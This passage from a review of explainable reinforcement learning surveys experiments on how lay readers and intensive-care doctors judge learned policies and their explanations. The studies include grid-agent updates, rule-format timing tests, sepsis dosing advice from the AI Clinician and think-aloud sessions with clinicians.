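*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) came closer to asking lay readers for a judgement. Its 280 participants corrected an agent that moved around a small grid. The agent earned 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for stepping in lava and 0.1 for every step. After each of five rounds, software searched a bank of policies trained in advance and picked the one that best matched the participant's corrections so far. Participants knew that the new policy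 could be better or worse than the old one.

Three of the four groups watched the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. One group saw the policies on the board (grid layout) they had just corrected, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. The fourth group only read a notice that the agent had changed.

The choice of board mattered most when the new policy was worse on average across 18 test boards. Participants who saw the board with the largest difference correctly kept the old policy 72.7 per cent of the time, compared with 42.0 per cent for those who saw the corrected board again and 50 per cent expected from guessing. Replaying the corrected board worked better for the narrower question of whether an update had helped on that board. When it had, participants who saw the replay recognised the improvement 89.8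 per cent of the time, compared with 77.7 per cent for those who saw the board with the largest difference.

Satisfaction did not reflect the difference in accuracy. Average ratings of the explanations were 4.98 for the replay and 4.90 for the largest difference, and the gap was not significant. Participants who saw the replay agreed more strongly that the explanations showed how their feedback had changed the agent, even though they were worse at recognising harmful changes.

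This study used only demonstrations as explanations, so it does not rank code, rules and text. But it shows that the choice of cases can matter a great deal within one format, and this probably applies to tables and summaries too. For example, a grower who sees only the rainy rows of the irrigation table would miss any errors in the other rows.

The method has two weaknesses for checking a policy. First, the board with the largest difference can mislead people about which policy is better overall. If the new policy is 5 points better on one board and 1 point worse on the other 17, it is about 0.67 points worse on average, but the demonstration would show it winning clearly. Second, the software uses the reward to choose the board. In the experiment, the reward was the agreed standard and everybody knew it. In medicine, where the reward omits part of what doctors care about, two policies could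 have similar scores on a case that a doctor would find alarming, and the software would probably not show it.

### Tables, trees and rules

Older experiments compared rule formats for classifiers, which make a single decision about each case. The best known, *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011), tested inexperienced readers on credit scoring. The readers preferred decision tables to the other formats and answered more accurately with them, according to the review of this literature in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019).

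Other comparisons have had different results. Lage and colleagues describe a 1992 study of games in which users preferred trees to tables, and a 2016 experiment that compared rule lists with decision sets. In a rule list, each rule applies only if all the earlier ones have failed, whereas each rule in a decision set applies independently. Participants described how a model decides in a given region faster and more accurately with the decision set.

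The structure of the policy may partly explain the conflicting results for tables and trees. A table works well when the same few conditions matter in every case, as they do in the irrigation policy. The driving tree has conditions at seven nodes. If all seven conditions were different, a table of every combination would need 2⁷ = 128 rows, while the tree has only eight outcomes. A developer could instead give each outcome its own row, but the rows would list different conditions and be harder to compare.

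Tambwekar and Gombolay did not include a table, so we don't know whether one would have done better than their tree. A table would at least let a developer put similar cases in neighbouring rows, as in the irrigation example.

### Text and speech during a task

Readers in these experiments had time to study the explanations. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) tested people who had to act while studying them. Their 38 participants played Overcooked-AI, a game in which two cooks prepare soup in a shared kitchen, with a trained agent as the other cook. One level of the agent's policy chooses a subtask, such as fetching an onion, and the other carries it out.

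Ten participants heard the agent announce its subtasks, 14 read the same messages at the bottom of the screen, and 14 got no explanation. Every participant played four 80-second sessions and completed the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire after each.

| Measure | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 3.12 | 3.15 |
| Effort (1 to 7) | 3.71 | 3.23 |
| Game score | 112.9 | 116.0 |
| Bond with the agent (1 to 7) | 4.26 | 3.23 |

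Neither workload nor game score differed significantly between text and speech. However, the 95 per cent interval for the difference in mental demand, calculated from the reported standard deviations, runs from about −1.1 to 1.2 points on a seven-point scale, which is too wide to show that the two are equally demanding. Several people in the text group also said that they had not noticed the messages until the later sessions, so a low workload rating for text may partly reflect unread messages.

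The clear difference was in the bond participants reported with the agent. It was weaker among those who heard the agent speak than among those who read its messages or those who got no explanation, who averaged 4.65. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that speech leads people to expect a partnership that this agent can't provide. Its policy chooses its subtask again at every step, so the agent may announce one and then switch to another. One participant in the text group noticed that the agent said it would do one thing "and then did B or C".

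That remark is relevant to judging a policy because the participant had noticed that the agent was inconsistent over time. The participant could not have seen this in a single message and had to remember an announcement and compare it with what the agent did next. A log listing each announced subtask beside the completed one would make the comparison easier, and the expert could read it after the game.

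Time pressure may also change which format works best. Fernandes and Sardinha describe an earlier Minecraft experiment by Paleja and colleagues in which novices performed better with short messages about what the agent was doing, but not with its full decision tree. Expert players did worse with explanations. A tree may help people who have time to read it but be of little use to people busy with the task.

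### What length, new terms and repetition cost

Two related studies measured how features of a set of rules affect how long people take to use them. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, recruited 600 people, and Lage and colleagues, a team with largely the same members, recruited 900. Both teams invented aliens for whom a computer supposedly recommended meals or medicines, so that prior knowledge would not affect the results. Participants saw an alien's circumstances or symptoms and a set of rules, and in the first study they checked whether a recommendation followed from the rules.

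The researchers varied the number of lines, the number of items in each rule's outcome, the number of times conditions recurred, and the number of "cognitive chunks". Doshi-Velez and Kim use this term for the basic units of an explanation, but in these experiments it means a new concept that combines several conditions. For the irrigation policy, a developer could define "thirsty" as "the soil is dry and rain is unlikely" and then write "if thirsty, give 10 mm" instead of writing out the full condition each time.

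The table shows the estimated change in response time, in seconds. Each range covers the meal and medicine settings, and the estimates include only correct answers.

| Change to the rules | 2018 study | 2019 study |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.3 to +3.8 | +1.0 to +1.2 |
| One more item in each outcome | +1.3 to +1.7 | +1.6 to +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +4.6 to +8.4 | +5.9 to +6.0 |
| Concepts written out instead of named | −11.8 to −15.3 | −7.9 to −13.0 |
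| One more occurrence of the conditions | +2.1 to +2.4 | +0.9 to +1.9 |

New concepts slowed participants more than any other addition in both studies. The researchers had expected naming a concept to save time over writing it out, but participants were slower with the names. With a named concept, the reader has to find the definition, work out whether it applies and return to the rule. Named definitions also add lines, but Narayanan and colleagues thought the slowdown was too large for the extra lines to explain.

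The effect of length on response time is less certain. Each extra line added about three times as much time in the first study as in the second, which used different questions and a wider range of tasks. After correction for multiple tests, the effect was significant in both settings in 2018 but in only one in 2019. (Lage and colleagues write that this was the meal setting, but the p-values in their table indicate the medicine setting.) No rule set in the length comparisons had more than ten lines, so the results are weak evidence about a policy with hundreds of rules.

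Repetition burdened readers the least. Its effect was significant in only one of the two settings in 2018 and in neither in 2019. This helps in choosing between a table, which repeats its conditions in every row, and nested code, which replaces some of them with "else". The experiments did not test nested code, but they give developers little reason to remove repeated conditions for the reader's sake.

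Longer response times did not generally come with more errors. The researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed, so participants could compensate for difficult rules by taking longer. A busy doctor might not have that extra time and could make mistakes instead. In the 2018 study, accuracy fell slightly with length in the medicine setting but rose with the number of new concepts, perhaps because the concepts made people concentrate. In the 2019 study, no change to the rules had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers excluded anyone who failed the practice questions, which left 452 participants in the first study and 367 in the second. The results therefore describe people who could already use the notation.

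Lage and colleagues added two further tasks, in which participants used the rules to make the recommendation themselves or said whether changing one of the alien's circumstances would alter a recommendation's correctness. The second task resembles a consistency check, since the reader applies the rules to two nearly identical cases. In the experiments on length, participants took 14 to 21 seconds longer on this task than on making one recommendation, and they made significantly more mistakes. Studies that only ask readers to predict single actions will probably underestimate how hard it is to judge a policy's consistency.

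There is also informal evidence that layout mattered. In pilot tests, both teams found that participants could follow rules more easily on separate lines than in paragraphs. Colouring the conditions and outcomes differently also helped. The first observation fits the later result that people predicted the car's actions better from a tree than from text.

The shortest explanation is not necessarily the best. Piltaver and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible*, warn that treating comprehensibility as simplicity can produce models that are neither accurate nor comprehensible. Readers may not prefer the shortest explanation either. For *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) ran a pilot survey in which 82 people compared pairs of explanations for an agent that had to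 cross a grid while avoiding traps and a monster. They tended to favour explanations that gave ample information and described the agent's strategy instead of its next action. But the survey measured only preferences, and the best next action was mostly obvious in that grid, which may have made explanations of single actions seem pointless.

Domain experts may also respond differently to named concepts. Every concept in the alien setting was new to the participants, so naming one didn't save them any effort. Doctors wouldn't have to look up "septic shock". Doshi-Velez and Kim give the similar example of "neurological disorder", which covers a collection of diseases and has a meaning for the expert. Lage and colleagues cite earlier work in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes made a program's output quicker to predict. A developer who wants to shorten a policy for an expert should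 therefore use terms from the expert's profession, check that the policy defines them the same way the profession does, and write out any condition that has no established name.

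## Experiments on doctors advised by a learned treatment policy

Doctors can compare a recommendation with the treatment they would have chosen, whereas readers in the alien experiments could judge one only by the rules they were given. Researchers have studied how intensive-care doctors respond when a learned policy recommends a treatment for sepsis. The doctors rejected most of the dangerous advice and often improved on poor advice, but there is little sign that explanations helped them. Each doctor saw only a few of a policy's decisions, so the experiments do not show whether doctors can judge a whole policy.

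### The AI Clinician and the missing right answer

The AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors, learned its policy from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients in Boston. On average it gives more vasopressor and less fluid than doctors do. In their 2019 reply to critics, Komorowski and colleagues say they limited it to actions that doctors took fairly often. In 513 of its 750 states, more than 5 per cent of the doctors' decisions matched the recommended action. Komorowski and colleagues call the system a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients.

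No test can settle whether a dose was right in sepsis, as a biopsy often can for a diagnosis. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) suggest giving at least 30 ml of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, or 2.1 litres for a 70 kg patient. If the patient's organs still lack blood flow after that, the guidelines suggest either a liberal or a restrictive fluid strategy, depending on the patient and the hospital, and rate the certainty of the evidence as low. *Restrictive Versus Liberal Fluid Strategy for Initial Resuscitation in Sepsis*, a meta-analysis, found fewer kidney and lung injuries with less fluid but no difference in overall mortality in the randomised trials.

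Researchers therefore need a substitute for the right answer. They have measured how much advice changes the dose a doctor chooses, tested how doctors respond to recommended doses so extreme that most specialists would reject them, and asked a panel of experts to rate every available treatment.

### Advice with and without an explanation

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, tested the AI Clinician's advice on 86 intensive-care doctors, 31 of them consultants. Each doctor worked through 16 cases on a computer, the first four as practice, and chose a fluid dose and a vasopressor dose for the next hour. Every doctor met four conditions, each with different patients:

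- the patient's data alone
- the data and the range of doses that other doctors had given to patients in the same state
- the data and the AI Clinician's recommended doses
- the data, the recommended doses and an explanation

The AI Clinician has 750 patient states and assigns each new patient to the state whose average is closest. To explain a recommendation, the software listed the five features, out of more than 40, on which the patient was closest to that state's average.

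The table gives the average difference from the doses that doctors chose for the same patients with the data alone.

| Added information | Fluid (ml/hr) | Vasopressor (mcg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

Both kinds of AI advice changed the doses significantly, and adding the explanation made no substantial difference. Nagendran and colleagues suggest that the recommendation alone may already have persuaded everyone who was open to persuasion, that the list may have been too basic, or that doctors facing one case after another may have quickly settled into a habit of using or ignoring it. The explanation did not significantly lengthen decisions, which took 83 seconds with it and 79 seconds with the recommendation alone. That could mean the explanation was easy to read or that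 doctors barely read it.

These shifts are absolute differences, so if doctors give an average of 200 ml/hr without advice, averages of 290 and 110 with advice both count as a shift of 90. For any given patient, the doctors differed between conditions, so ordinary variation between doctors would also produce some shift. The figures therefore show that advice changed prescriptions, but not that it improved them or always moved them towards the recommended dose. Advice made doses vary more between doctors when the recommendation was above the usual dose, and less when it was below.

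### Rejecting dangerous doses

A doctor who follows good advice and ignores bad advice could show the same average shift as one who does the reverse. A later experiment in a simulated intensive-care ward distinguished between these two cases. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the decisions of all 38 doctors in the experiment. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports where 19 of them looked.

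The doctors examined a mannequin, read its chart and monitor, and told a nurse, played by an experimenter, what doses they would give. A large screen then displayed a recommendation with four explanations:

- a sentence saying how much higher the recommended action's Q-value was than those of the alternatives
- the predicted change in short-term mortality
- the five most important features of the patient
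- the three past cases with the most influence on training

The doctors could then change their doses. They also said whether they would stop a machine that was about to carry out the recommendation.

The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves. Each doctor saw six patients, four with safe advice and two with advice to give an extreme overdose or underdose. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply raise the vasopressor dose for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high.

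Doctors stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. The first figure rises to 92 per cent if it includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion. In their abstract, Festor and colleagues compare 92 per cent with 29 per cent, but the 29 per cent does not include such requests, so 83 against 29 is the fairer comparison. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion more often than senior ones (70 against 28 per cent). The nurse then followed a script to challenge each doctor's decision about one unsafe recommendation, and changed the doctor's mind only 5 per cent of the time.

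These doctors may have done well because the errors were so large. They had also committed to a dose before they saw the advice, which gave them something to compare it with. By contrast, Nagendran and colleagues (2023) cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10 per cent correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem.

Eye tracking showed that doctors' gaze settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Nearly all the extra attention went to the recommendation itself, according to Nagendran and colleagues. Doctors did not look back at the chart or monitor more than they did when the advice was safe, probably because they recognised the dose as dangerous from what they already knew about the patient.

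This is only weak evidence that the explanations were useless. Fixations on them averaged 94 with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but the study had too few participants to establish whether the difference was real. Every doctor saw explanations, so nobody knows how many unsafe doses they would have rejected without them. The explanations for a given patient were also the same whether the recommended dose was safe or unsafe, so a doctor could not have used them to tell which dose was on the screen.

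### Better decisions than the advice

Complicated patients are a harder test, because the doctor and the policy may both be unsure what to do. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues studied such patients in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), using a different system whose underlying model they had introduced in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026). The model finds the 100 past cases most similar to the patient, groups them by treatment, and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate. Although it doesn't use reinforcement learning, it is still a learned policy, because it maps each patient's condition to one of 12 combinations of fluid and vasopressor treatment.

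On the records of 6,928 patients, this policy scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors who had treated them, on a scale where survival scores 15 points and death scores −15. Sivaraman and colleagues calculated the score by importance sampling, the method that Jeter and colleagues had criticised. The advantage disappeared in complex cases. The policy scored 2.98 points lower than the doctors among patients with abnormal results in many organ systems, and 1.43 points lower where the plausible treatments differed widely. Neither deficit was statistically significant, but in both groups the policy did significantly worse relative to doctors than it did in other patients.

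Sivaraman and colleagues then gave 228 US critical care physicians four to six complex cases based on real patients. For each case, the physicians chose from 14 to 16 treatments for the next four hours. Five experienced specialists had already rated every treatment from 1 to 7 without seeing the policy's advice, and the highest-rated treatments for each patient counted as optimal. Each physician received one type of advice and made one decision without any.

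| Advice | Optimal choices | Expected if physicians always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | n/a |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid, although Sivaraman and colleagues had expected less prescriptive advice to protect physicians from relying on poor recommendations. The advantage is less certain than the percentages suggest, because the difference was only just significant (p = 0.049) in the preregistered analysis, which used the full seven-point ratings. No type of advice led to significantly better decisions than having none.

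Physicians also had information that the policy lacked, including the examination findings and scans in the written cases. Some treatments depended on how the patient responded, such as giving fluid first and adding a vasopressor if it did not help, and the policy could not recommend such a plan. The 31.8 per cent figure therefore applies only to its advice on six deliberately difficult cases, judged by physicians who had more information about the patients.

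Sivaraman and colleagues arranged the treatments in a grid, with fluids along one side and vasopressors along the other, to find out how physicians improved on the advice. When the single recommendation was poor, 38.8 per cent of physicians chose a treatment one step away from it, compared with 25.5 per cent of unaided physicians. This increase was not quite significant, but when the advice was poor, the neighbouring treatments were optimal far more often than those farther away. When the recommendation was good, the share choosing a neighbouring treatment fell from 48.7 to 21.3 per cent. Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation" and think that surprising advice made physicians reassess the patient.

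These numbers also fit a simpler explanation, that every physician moves one step toward the advice, whether it is good or bad. Unaided physicians were more often one step away from good recommendations than from poor ones, so this shift would bring many of them to the good recommendations but leave them one step short of the poor ones. It would improve decisions whenever the best treatment lay between the physician's first idea and the advice.

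For example, suppose a physician plans to give fluid and one vasopressor, the policy recommends neither, and the best plan is one vasopressor without fluid. A physician who follows only half of the advice, dropping the fluid but keeping the vasopressor, reaches the best plan. In another patient, the same compromise could make a good plan worse. The researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, and six cases are too few to tell whether physicians reassessed the patient or partly followed the advice and happened to reach a better plan.

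Physicians tended to accept the policy's fluid plan but adjust its vasopressor plan, which agrees with the think-aloud study *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*. They seem to have deferred to the policy where the evidence allows more choice of treatment.

### Why ratings of usefulness are a poor guide

Developers often ask experts whether an explanation was useful, because the question is easy to ask. In the 2023 experiment, doctors in training gave the feature lists an average of 2.2 out of 5 and senior doctors gave them 2.0. These ratings did not correlate with how closely a doctor's doses followed the explained advice. In the simulation, ratings of the explanations did not correlate with how often doctors looked at them. Doctors rated the influential past cases lowest of the four explanations, at 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4, but this explanation drew the most attention relative to the space it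 took up.

Neither comparison proves that the doctors misjudged what helped them. An explanation can help a doctor by exposing bad advice, which the doctor then does not follow. Doctors may also have looked longest at the past cases because these contained the most text. To test the ratings properly, researchers would have to compare them with the quality of the doctors' decisions.

Sivaraman and colleagues come closer to doing so. Their participants' usability ratings did not differ significantly between the three types of advice, but the quality of their decisions did. Experts' opinions thus seem to be an unreliable guide to what helps them, as lay readers' were when they considered text more useful than a tree but made worse predictions with it.

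More specific questions may produce better answers. After each case, Sivaraman and colleagues asked whether the advice had influenced the physician in any of eight ways. Physicians who saw a single recommendation more often said that it had given them an initial plan or made them doubt their own. Both answers are consistent with how their choices changed.

Written comments can also suggest explanations that a rating would miss. Eight participants, all in the two groups that saw options instead of one recommendation, wrote that the advice added to their burden. Sivaraman and colleagues suspect that the options took attention away from the patient, but they did not measure workload.

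### An implausible explanation or an implausible policy

Several doctors in the 2023 experiment objected that the features in the explanation were not physiologically plausible. Nagendran and colleagues see a paradox in this. A policy is most valuable when it has found a pattern that doctors have missed, but a doctor who expects explanations to match known physiology will not find that pattern convincing. The doctor may also be right, if the policy has learned a coincidence, and the objection alone does not show whether the pattern is real.

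In the dispute over the AI Clinician, Jeter and colleagues reported that their version withheld treatment from a patient with low blood pressure, and they took this as evidence of a fault. Komorowski and colleagues replied that one patient proves nothing. They added that the patient's own doctors had tolerated a mean pressure of 50 mm Hg for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressors, so the record probably omitted something important. They also argued that doctors often give too much fluid to improve blood pressure and urine output, which harms long-term survival. Both teams included doctors, and the advice alone was not enough to settle which team was right.

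Another possibility is that the list in the 2023 experiment did not explain the dose at all. It showed only which features made the patient typical of their state. If a patient's blood sodium was exactly average for the state but their blood pressure was well above the state's average, sodium would come top of the list and blood pressure might not appear. A doctor would reasonably object that sodium is no reason to give a vasopressor. Doctors could not have used the list to discover that a dose was wrong, because it would stay the same even if a developer doubled the recommended dose for everyone in that state.

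A developer can check for this problem by changing the sodium value in the patient's record and rerunning the policy. If no realistic value changes the dose, the fault the doctor found is in the explanation, not the policy. If the dose does change, the developer can count the past patients the recommendation is based on and check whether the pattern also appears in another hospital's records. A pattern that passes both checks may still have an unrecorded cause, which only a prospective trial can rule out.

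Choosing explanations by how plausible experts find them would make the problem worse, because it favours explanations that repeat textbook medicine even when the policy does something else. It would hide the same faults that a language model's tidy summary does. An expert's objection should prompt an investigation of the policy, but approval of an explanation is no reason to skip one.

### A few recommendations from a large policy

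All these experiments tested how doctors use advice on one patient at one moment. If Nagendran and colleagues divided the 12 main cases evenly among the four conditions, each doctor saw the AI Clinician's recommendations for six patients, while its policy covers 750 states. The researchers chose patients who were as varied as possible, which is sensible for measuring the influence of advice but makes it unlikely that a doctor would see two similar patients receive different treatments.

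Faults that develop over time were equally hard to see. For example, the premature discharges in Ji and colleagues' simulations became visible only at the end of a patient's stay. A doctor who sees only a single dose cannot know whether the policy will reverse it four hours later.

One result suggests that doctors notice a policy's inconsistency when the display shows it. Six of Sivaraman and colleagues' participants complained that the options they saw contradicted each other, and one found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". Five of the six were in the group shown two or three options. Showing a single recommendation went with the best treatment decisions, but it may be a bad format for examining the policy, because it would have hidden that the policy rated opposite treatments almost equally.

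An experiment on judging policies could use the same doctors and cases with a different task. Researchers could plant known faults in a policy, show doctors its advice for pairs of similar patients or for one patient over a whole day, and count how many faults the doctors find with each explanation format. They would also need policies without planted faults to count false alarms.

Experts can also assess a policy without any explanation of it. The five specialists in Sivaraman and colleagues' study rated treatments without knowing what the policy recommended, and their ratings still showed how poor its advice was in these cases. But the work was slow. They rated 88 treatments for six patients and had to discuss 28 of the treatments because their ratings differed too much. The AI Clinician has 25 actions in each of 750 states, or 18,750 combinations, so a panel could rate only a small sample,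 and someone would have to choose which states to include.

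## Interviews and think-aloud sessions with domain experts

The dose experiments measured what doctors did after seeing a recommendation, but not why they did it. Two doctors may reject the same vasopressor dose, one because the patient has a weak heart and the other because he never follows a computer's advice. A developer can check only the first reason. Researchers learn such reasons by interviewing experts or asking them to think aloud. In these studies, experts often accepted only part of a recommendation, and they asked for information that many explanations omit. The studies are small, however, and domain experts looked at a policy as a whole in only one of them.

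### How a think-aloud study works

In a think-aloud session, the participant does a task and says whatever comes to mind, while the researcher mostly keeps quiet. In the protocol of *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, the researcher speaks only after about ten seconds of silence. Sivaraman and colleagues told doctors to talk as if a trainee were shadowing them, and asked "What are you thinking right now?" if the doctors stopped talking. After a session, researchers label each remark in the transcript, for instance as a hypothesis or a plan, and look for patterns.

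Anjara, Janik and colleagues (2023) held think-aloud sessions with ten oncologists for *Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols*. They warn that people can voice only what is in their working memory, and that a demanding task may leave them too little capacity to talk. Think-aloud records may therefore be least complete for the hardest cases. The researchers suggest also examining the decisions participants make.

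Participants' decisions can reveal an influence that they don't report. One patient in Sivaraman and colleagues' study may have had too much fluid in his body. Of the 19 doctors whose screen mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove fluid, 12 considered giving them, compared with one of the six doctors without AI. The doctors gave differing accounts of whether the AI had affected them, but the gap between the groups suggests that merely mentioning diuretics made doctors more likely to consider them.

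### Ignore, rely, consider or negotiate

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* describes sessions with 24 intensive-care clinicians, 15 of them senior physicians, from one American hospital system. The researchers retrained the AI Clinician on 18,143 patients and built a screen that charted each patient's vital signs, test results and treatments in four-hour steps. Each clinician decided whether to increase, reduce or maintain fluids and vasopressors for four patients. The researchers had picked moments when the policy's advice differed from what doctors most often did. The amount of help increased from one patient to the next:

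1. no recommendation
2. a recommendation in words
3. the recommendation and a chart of the five features that contributed most to the patient's classification
4. the recommendation and a chart of five treatments, ranked by the policy's estimate of their value and coloured by how often doctors had chosen them

Clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale with the feature chart than with words alone. But their choices fully matched the recommendation about 42 per cent of the time in every format, compared with 33 per cent when they hadn't seen the recommendation. They also rated cases 1.08 points harder with the ranked treatments than with no AI. All the clinicians saw the formats in the same order, so practice or tiredness may explain part of these differences.

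The remarks help to explain why agreement changed so little.

| Pattern | Clinicians | Use of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Kept to their own plan every time |
| Negotiate | 12 | Accepted some parts and changed, delayed or rejected others |
| Consider | 3 | Followed it when unsure and overrode it when confident |
| Rely | 2 | Accepted at least part of it every time |

In 14 of their 36 decisions with AI, the negotiators accepted the advice on fluids or on vasopressors, but not both. Some agreed with a treatment but postponed it. One clinician wanted to give fluid first and add the vasopressor a couple of hours later if the patient didn't respond. A count of accepted recommendations would not capture this agreement. It would also not capture the effect on a clinician in the "ignore" group who gave fluid as planned but said the advice had made them think more about vasopressors.

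Clinicians' trust in the AI rarely depended on the type of patient, so they were not working out where the policy was reliable. The researchers propose that developers and domain experts instead extract specific behaviours from the policy and validate each one for a defined group of patients. Experts would then judge a few general statements rather than many individual recommendations.

### What clinicians compared the advice with

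One physician objected that the third of the policy's five fluid levels, 75 ml over four hours, was like "sprinkling water on her". The levels came from dividing past doses into equally common groups, and most four-hour periods probably involved little fluid. The policy's score of 83.8 on a scale from −100 to 100 did not reveal this design fault. Clinicians also objected to committing to risky treatments for four hours, because they would normally check the effect of fluid after an hour or two.

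Other comparisons are weaker evidence of a fault. Eight clinicians expected the AI to follow the sepsis guidelines, which usually start with fluid, but the guidelines allow exceptions and some evidence favours earlier vasopressors. Five clinicians used their own practice as the standard. One of them could imagine trusting a system that matched their decisions 95 per cent of the time, but this measure has the same weakness as a fidelity score.

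Eleven clinicians said they would want more bedside information, such as an ultrasound scan or a test of how the patient responds to having their legs raised. These tests can help settle a disagreement about one patient. An expert reading a policy's rules has no patient to examine, so the developer needs to state which bedside findings the policy does not use.

Like the feature list in the 2023 dose experiment, the feature chart showed how the software had classified the patient, not why it recommended a treatment. But some clinicians looked in the chart for the reason behind a recommendation. One had assumed that the advice depended on central venous pressure, found blood urea nitrogen in the chart instead, and tried to guess the connection. Another rejected the advice because low urea nitrogen seemed a poor reason to start fluids.

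### Which information prompted second thoughts

In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman and colleagues divided AI advice into eight kinds of information, which they call cues. They first followed six intensive-care teams on morning rounds in four hospitals and interviewed some of the clinicians. Then 25 fellows, qualified doctors in specialist training, thought aloud about four complex patients, using AI for three of them. The cues came from the 100 past patients most similar to the current one.

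| Cue | Main effects on the doctors' thinking |
|---|---|
| Features typical of similar patients | None observed |
| Features unusual among similar patients | Looked again at conflicting evidence |
| Predicted risk | Sought more information if it was moderate, felt surer of their plan if it was high or low |
| Difference in risk between treatments | Doubted their plan or chose between two plans |
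| How often doctors chose a treatment | Felt reassured if it was common, had doubts if it was rare |
| Whether most doctors chose the same treatment | Often followed a consensus, felt free to choose if there was none |
| Mention of a treatment | Considered it |
| Recommended treatment | Accepted, adapted or rejected it |

The first row may help explain why the list of typical features had no measurable effect in the 2023 dose experiment. Unusual features were more useful. Five doctors saw a note that one patient had a history of heart-valve disease, which might make extra fluid dangerous. Four of them looked for other signs, decided that the disease had resolved, and concluded that she could take more fluid. The system would have suggested the opposite, so the note helped them reach an independent judgement.

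Doctors reconsidered their plans mainly because of differences in predicted risk and because they learned that few other doctors had chosen a treatment. In four cases, a doctor dropped a plan because few others had chosen it. One of them had wanted to stop fluids and give diuretics, but looked for another way to deal with the excess fluid after seeing that almost nobody had done so.

Doctors can be swayed by their peers' choices, whether or not those choices are right. For a patient in her eighties, every participant who saw that most doctors had withheld vasopressors decided to give fluids. The patient's actual doctors had given diuretics, and nobody knows which choice was better. Three of the 24 clinicians in the earlier study worried that showing peers' choices would steer novices towards common mistakes.

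### Where AI input caused friction

The doctors saw little use for AI in the first response to sepsis, which guidelines and hospital rules largely settle. At that stage, they wanted it only to confirm what they were doing. They were more interested in help with decisions that vary between doctors, such as how much fluid to give or when to withdraw a treatment. Developers may find it hard to tell these situations apart, since the researchers had chosen patients for their complexity and many participants considered them straightforward.

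Doctors also disliked seeing treatments they would never consider and getting no predictions for ones they would. The interactive screens gave no prediction if fewer than 10 of the 100 similar patients had received the treatment. One doctor complained that the screen "never really provided an answer". However, a missing prediction is useful to someone checking a policy. A similar warning could have alerted an expert to the tiny samples that probably lay behind the AI Clinician's large vasopressor doses.

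Doctors disagreed about which outcome mattered. One thought survival was the right measure, while another thought more about getting patients off vasopressors. An explanation that reports only predicted mortality does not address the second doctor's concern.

These findings are tentative. Only five or six doctors saw each screen for each patient, and the screens combined several cues, so the effect of any one cue is hard to isolate. Most of the cues also described past patients rather than a policy's decisions. The findings show what can change a doctor's mind about treatment, which is only indirect evidence of what would help a doctor find a fault in a policy.

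### Asking a policy why, why not and when

With PolicyExplainer, an expert can question a policy directly. Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Why?*, fit a decision tree to the policy and use it to answer three kinds of question:

- **Why this action?** The software displays the conditions along the tree's path for the current state.
- **Why not another action?** It finds the most similar state in which the agent takes that other action, and displays the conditions for both.
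- **When does the agent take this action?** It displays the three rules for the action that cover the most states.

The answers appear as coloured lines running through the relevant features and their ranges.

Suppose a grower asks why the irrigation policy gives dry soil 10 mm and not 12 mm when rain is unlikely. The only state that gets 12 mm is wetter soil with the same forecast. The two states differ only in the soil, so the answer shows the fault, which is that the policy gives wetter soil more water. "When" questions are less reliable for finding rare faults because, if ten rules lead to an action, the software omits the seven that cover the fewest states.

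Mishra and colleagues first tested the system on ten computer science graduate students who were not experts in reinforcement learning. The students compared its visual answers about a simulated taxi with text from an older method, which listed every condition in long sentences. They rated the visual answers as easier to understand and process, all ten preferred them, and several gave up on the text. But the students decided for themselves when they had understood an answer, and nobody tested whether they were right. The result is evidence against long, mechanical sentences, but it doesn't show that visual answers are better than a short, well-written explanation.

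### What three HIV and vaccine researchers could judge

Mishra and colleagues then worked for several weeks with three researchers who study HIV and vaccines and had no technical knowledge of reinforcement learning. The policy prescribed no drugs, one of two types of drug, or both for simulated patients described by six measurements, such as the amount of free virus. A specialist operated the software while the researchers decided what to examine. All three found the system easy to use and understand, but the study didn't test how they would manage without the specialist.

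One researcher judged the policy's consistency from a map on which each dot was a patient state, coloured by the chosen treatment. States with similar measurements lay close together. The researcher saw clusters of one colour, concluded that the agent had learned to give the same drugs to similar patients, and noticed one state that lay apart. The researcher did not need to read any code or rules to make this judgement.

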